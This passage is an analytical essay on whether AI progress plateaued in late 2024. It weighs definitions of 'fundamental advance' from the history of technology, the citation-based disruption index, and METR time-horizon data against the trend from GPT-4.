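The opposing view, that technology can progress through small improvements without fundamental advances, is much older than computing. Dosi and Nelson quote Bernard de Mandeville, who wrote in the early eighteenth century about the warship, one of the most complex machines of his day. He thought people credited its design to genius when it came from many generations of fairly ordinary builders, each improving on the last. A historian who looked only for fundamental advances would have missed most of the ship's improvement.

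The time horizons of language models grew almost 30,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, although the transformer changes that Gundlach and colleagues could test had little effect on efficiency. Most of the gain therefore came from larger budgets, better data and new training methods. It would be odd for anyone interested in what AI can do to call those seven years a plateau.

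*AI is Racing Forward*, an essay from late 2024, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that the rate of improvement suggests AGI will arrive by 2026 or 2027, perhaps with a mild delay, and that convincing reasons to expect otherwise were running out. The essay agrees that progress was fast but argues that AGI was much further away than he supposed, comparing AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific. People tend to test AI on self-contained tasks with clear answers, such as passing a bar exam, which are also the easiest tasks to train it on. They rarely consider tasks that AI cannot yet attempt, such as managing a room full of eight-year-olds.

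So Amodei and Bouchard disagree partly about how far the present approach can take AI. Amodei's argument depends on the trend continuing until AI reaches human level, and Bouchard's depends on it ending before then. Past growth is compatible with both, because it is hard to estimate a curve's ceiling from its early data.

### Who decides what is fundamental

A reader of Bouchard's post offered a bet. One of them would choose a video-generating model from 2023, the other would choose one from 2025, and strangers in a coffee shop would decide which made more realistic videos. Bouchard instead proposed betting a $10 donation on whether language models such as GPT-5 had made more than trivial progress on learning from video by methods that do not predict pixels. An expert in deep learning would decide.

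The 2025 model would almost certainly win the first bet, and Bouchard would have a good chance of winning the second. A judge could settle the first bet from the results alone, but would have to decide which methods have a future to settle the second. Experts disagree about that, and many of them have built careers on one of the methods.

The answer also depends on which part of a technology one examines. Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, reviewed studies of *dominant designs*, a concept close to Sahal's guidepost. Some studies looked for these designs in whole products and others in components. Even two studies of hard disks described the dominant design differently. One identified it with IBM's Winchester drive in a series of shrinking diameters, and the other with a set of five features, such as the position of the motor.

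Whether a change counts as a fundamental advance can depend on whether we consider the whole device or one of its components. Manufacturers refined hard disks but kept their basic arrangement through the two decades of falling costs that Farmer and Lafond recorded. In 1997, however, drives began to read data using giant magnetoresistance, a physical effect whose discovery later won a Nobel Prize. This was a fundamental advance in the component that reads the disk.

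AI has the same ambiguity. The transformer, introduced in 2017, was a new basic design if "basic design" means the architecture, but a refinement if it means the practice of training large neural networks on large amounts of data. Under the second definition, the last fundamental advance came in 2012 or earlier. Murmann and Frenken propose ranking components by how many of the product's functions each one affects, and counting a change to a high-ranking component as a change to the core. This is less arbitrary than relying on intuition, though someone still has to list the functions.

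New advances are also hard to judge. When another reader asked what would count as progress on video, Bouchard suggested V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, but said that higher test scores would not be enough, and that what mattered was the model's underlying ideas and where further research might take them. Finding out where ideas lead can take years, as it did with the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grew with budgets. Someone who declares a plateau today could therefore be overlooking an advance that has already happened.

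Another worry is that critics will redefine what is fundamental after each success, though they sometimes have good reason to. Bouchard points out that GPT-4 scores well above 100 on IQ tests. Hardly anyone concludes from this that it is a general intelligence, and it is more reasonable to conclude that IQ tests measure something different in machines. Bouchard also cites an experiment in which image classifiers recognised 99.6% of objects in ordinary positions but only 67.1% in unusual ones, such as a folding chair turned upside down. People did equally well with both kinds of position. The first score alone would have given a misleading impression of how well the classifiers understood the objects.

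Even so, critics need to say in advance what they would accept as a fundamental advance, and the same applies to Ge and colleagues' claim about breakthroughs. *AI is Racing Forward* is by a writer who predicted in April 2023 that replacing software engineers would take several fundamental advances comparable to the transformer. In late 2024 the same writer accepted OpenAI's o1 as at least one advance of the kind that might be needed, and still expected more. Bouchard's six problems are specific enough to help set such criteria, although the post gives no threshold for progress on any of them and argues that quantifying them too early would do more harm than good.

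### Trained reasoning as a test case

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is the best recent test of the definition. *AI is Racing Forward* treats it as a breakthrough because it required a new approach to training and did not come from making models larger. Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* calls it a new paradigm because a model could now give better answers by thinking for longer once its training had finished. The article compares AI to the car industry about fifteen years earlier, when improvements to combustion engines were slowing but hybrids and electric cars were coming onto the market.

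There is also a good case for calling it an extension of known methods. Reinforcement learning is decades older than the transformer, and developers had already used it to make chatbots more helpful. In 2022, Google researchers showed that language models solve more problems when prompted to write out their steps. But the transformer also combined known parts. Its central mechanism, attention, had already appeared in translation systems based on LSTMs. In Basnet and Magee's model, every invention combines older ideas, so a definition of fundamental advances that excludes combinations would rule out almost every invention.

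Sahal's and Dosi's tests seem to classify trained reasoning differently. On Sahal's test it looks like refinement, because the basic architecture did not change. On Dosi's test it looks more like a new paradigm, because engineers could begin improving how a model uses computation while answering. Murmann and Frenken's ranking would depend on how many abilities the change affected. The Centre for Future Generations mentions mathematics and software engineering, which are important but far from everything people want from AI.

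The same dispute arose over o3, the successor to o1, in the replies to Bouchard's post. In December 2024 o3 reached roughly human performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. François Chollet, who designed the test, called this a "genuine breakthrough". A reader argued that the result must count as some progress on generalisation and data efficiency, two of Bouchard's six problems.

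Bouchard replied that neural networks had been able to generalise slightly since AlexNet, which could often recognise a dog even if it was wearing a party hat. The ability was tiny then, and Bouchard thought it was still tiny and that any gains since had not brought strong generalisation within reach.

The reader objected that if the ability existed before o3, "no progress" was still wrong. The reader also argued that o3 had combined its 1,024 attempts at each puzzle statistically into one answer, rather than simply guessing until it was right. GPT-3 would probably have failed even with a trillion attempts, so o3 must have been better at generalising in at least that sense.

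Bouchard conceded that AI systems could improve incrementally at all of these things, but thought the point was whether they were getting meaningfully closer to general intelligence. That position is coherent, but it replaces a claim about progress on six problems with one about distance from a goal, and nobody knows how far away that goal is. The reader has the stronger argument about "no progress", but whether AI systems are getting meaningfully closer to general intelligence remains an open question.

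### Measuring novelty by citations

An objective measure of novelty would settle some of these disputes. The best-known attempt is *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023), which covers 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. It uses the *CD index*, which is based on the idea that a fundamental advance makes earlier work less relevant. Later researchers should therefore cite such an advance without citing the papers it drew on, whereas they should cite a refinement along with its sources.

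Let *i* be the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, *j* the number that cite both it and its references, and *k* the number that cite only its references. The index is

CD = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*),

and runs from −1 for pure refinement to 1 for complete disruption. If 60 papers cite only the new one, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, the index is 0.4.

Park, Leahey and Funk found that the average disruption index for papers, based on citations from the first five years after publication, fell by more than 90% in every broad field of science between 1945 and 2010. Patents showed a similar decline from 1980. However, the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed about the same while the total amount of research grew enormously. Whether this is a plateau depends on whether the term refers to the number of fundamental advances or their share of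 all research.

Holst and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that missing data explain most of the decline. If the database lists no references for a paper, it can't count later papers that cite those references, so *j* and *k* are both zero. The index is then *i*/*i*, or 1, and the paper appears completely disruptive. Such records are much more common for older papers, and often the paper did contain references that the database missed.

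An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose papers with references always have an average index of 0.02, and the share of papers without any falls from 40% to 2%. The overall average falls from 0.41 to 0.04, about 90%, even though research has not become less disruptive. Park, Leahey and Funk have replied that a decline remains when they account for these records. The size of the decline is therefore in doubt, and the original figure is poor evidence that fundamental advances have become rare.

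The index would be of limited use for AI even with perfect data. A method from late 2024 cannot have five years of citations until late 2029, and companies do not publish everything they invent. According to the Centre for Future Generations, they closely guard the secrets of their reasoning models. An unpublished advance could be missing from citation counts, or the credit could go to whoever later published a similar method.

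### The plateau claims of late 2024

The definitions came into conflict in the autumn of 2024, when many people claimed that AI had reached a plateau. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, published that August, Leicht (2024) had warned that progress could plateau if investors lost patience with unprofitable companies, or if language models proved unsuitable for important tasks, such as those that require more independent action. OpenAI released o1-preview in September.

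In November The Information reported that OpenAI had delayed the successor to GPT-4 because the new model had improved less than expected. Sutskever told Reuters that gains from scaling up *pre-training*, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, had plateaued. The Centre for Future Generations refers to leaks suggesting that Google DeepMind and Anthropic had the same difficulty.

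NDTV's *After A Meteoric Rise, Artificial Intelligence Progress Now Slowing Down?* (2024), an agency report from 18 November, collected the reactions. Marcus said it had always been a fantasy that language models would become AGI through continued scaling. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, thought the "bigger is better" approach was bound to reach a limit. Scott Stevenson, whose company Spellbook makes legal software, blamed a reliance on feeding models more text, the supply of which is finite. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted "There is no wall" without explaining what he meant.

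Headlines about a slowdown in AI combined claims by Sutskever, Stevenson and Marcus that were about different things. Sutskever was talking about one way of using computation, and he added that "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." Stevenson himself said that teaching models to spend more time thinking had brought "radical improvements". Marcus's claim was about AGI, and could hold even if models kept improving quickly.

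OpenAI released the delayed model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Altman had announced that it would be the company's last without built-in reasoning. By then, o1 and o3 had become the main evidence of progress.

The claims can now be checked against METR's time horizons, which did not exist in November 2024. The table below starts from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and assumes that horizons doubled every 197 days, the average pace since 2019.

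| Date | Model | Horizon expected from the trend | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 16 minutes | about 5 minutes |
| December 2024 | o1 | 32 minutes | 40 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 112 minutes | 320 minutes |

The evidence for a slowdown was strongest in the spring of 2024, when GPT-4o was at less than a third of the expected level. The headlines came half a year later, and by December the shortfall had gone. The reports from inside the companies may well have been accurate, but they described disappointing results from one method when another was already working.

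The next table applies the main definitions to November 2024 and to November 2025, when Bouchard's post appeared.

| Definition of a plateau | November 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No new record for a year | No | No |
| Horizon below the trend from GPT-4 | Yes in May, no by December | No |
| Shrinking gains from larger pre-training runs | Yes, according to the reports | Unclear, as developers had shifted effort to reasoning |
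| No fundamental advance for a year, counting trained reasoning as one | No | Yes, unless o3 or something later also counts |
| No fundamental advance for a year, without counting trained reasoning | Yes | Yes |

Under the fourth row's definition, AI was not on a plateau when the newspapers said it was, but had reached one a year later, after the time horizon had grown eightfold. A longer time limit would remove this odd result, but the choice of limit is as arbitrary as a threshold for the growth rate. Under the last row's definition, AI was on a plateau throughout, and possibly had been since 2017, so that definition cannot distinguish the slow spring of 2024 from the fast year that followed.

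Sutskever told Reuters in 2024 that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that an age of "wonder and discovery" had returned. A year later he instead placed the age of scaling between 2020 and 2025. Both remarks were informal, but they suggest that a plateau of ideas is hard to date, even for someone who worked on many of the ideas.

The episode still gives the advance-based view some support. Performance recovered after developers changed their methods, much as in Ge and colleagues' model of base and reasoning ability. In November 2024, it was reasonable to claim that pre-training alone would not sustain the trend. The mistake was to conclude that the trend would stop, which also required assuming that no other method was ready.

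Leicht had expected a switch to a different technical approach to temporarily reduce the output of breakthroughs and products. The switch to reasoning caused no visible dip, probably because developers could apply the new training to models they already had. Having to start over with another architecture might be more disruptive. Measured progress could then slow while the field made a fundamental advance, and speed up sharply once developers applied the computing power they had accumulated in the meantime.
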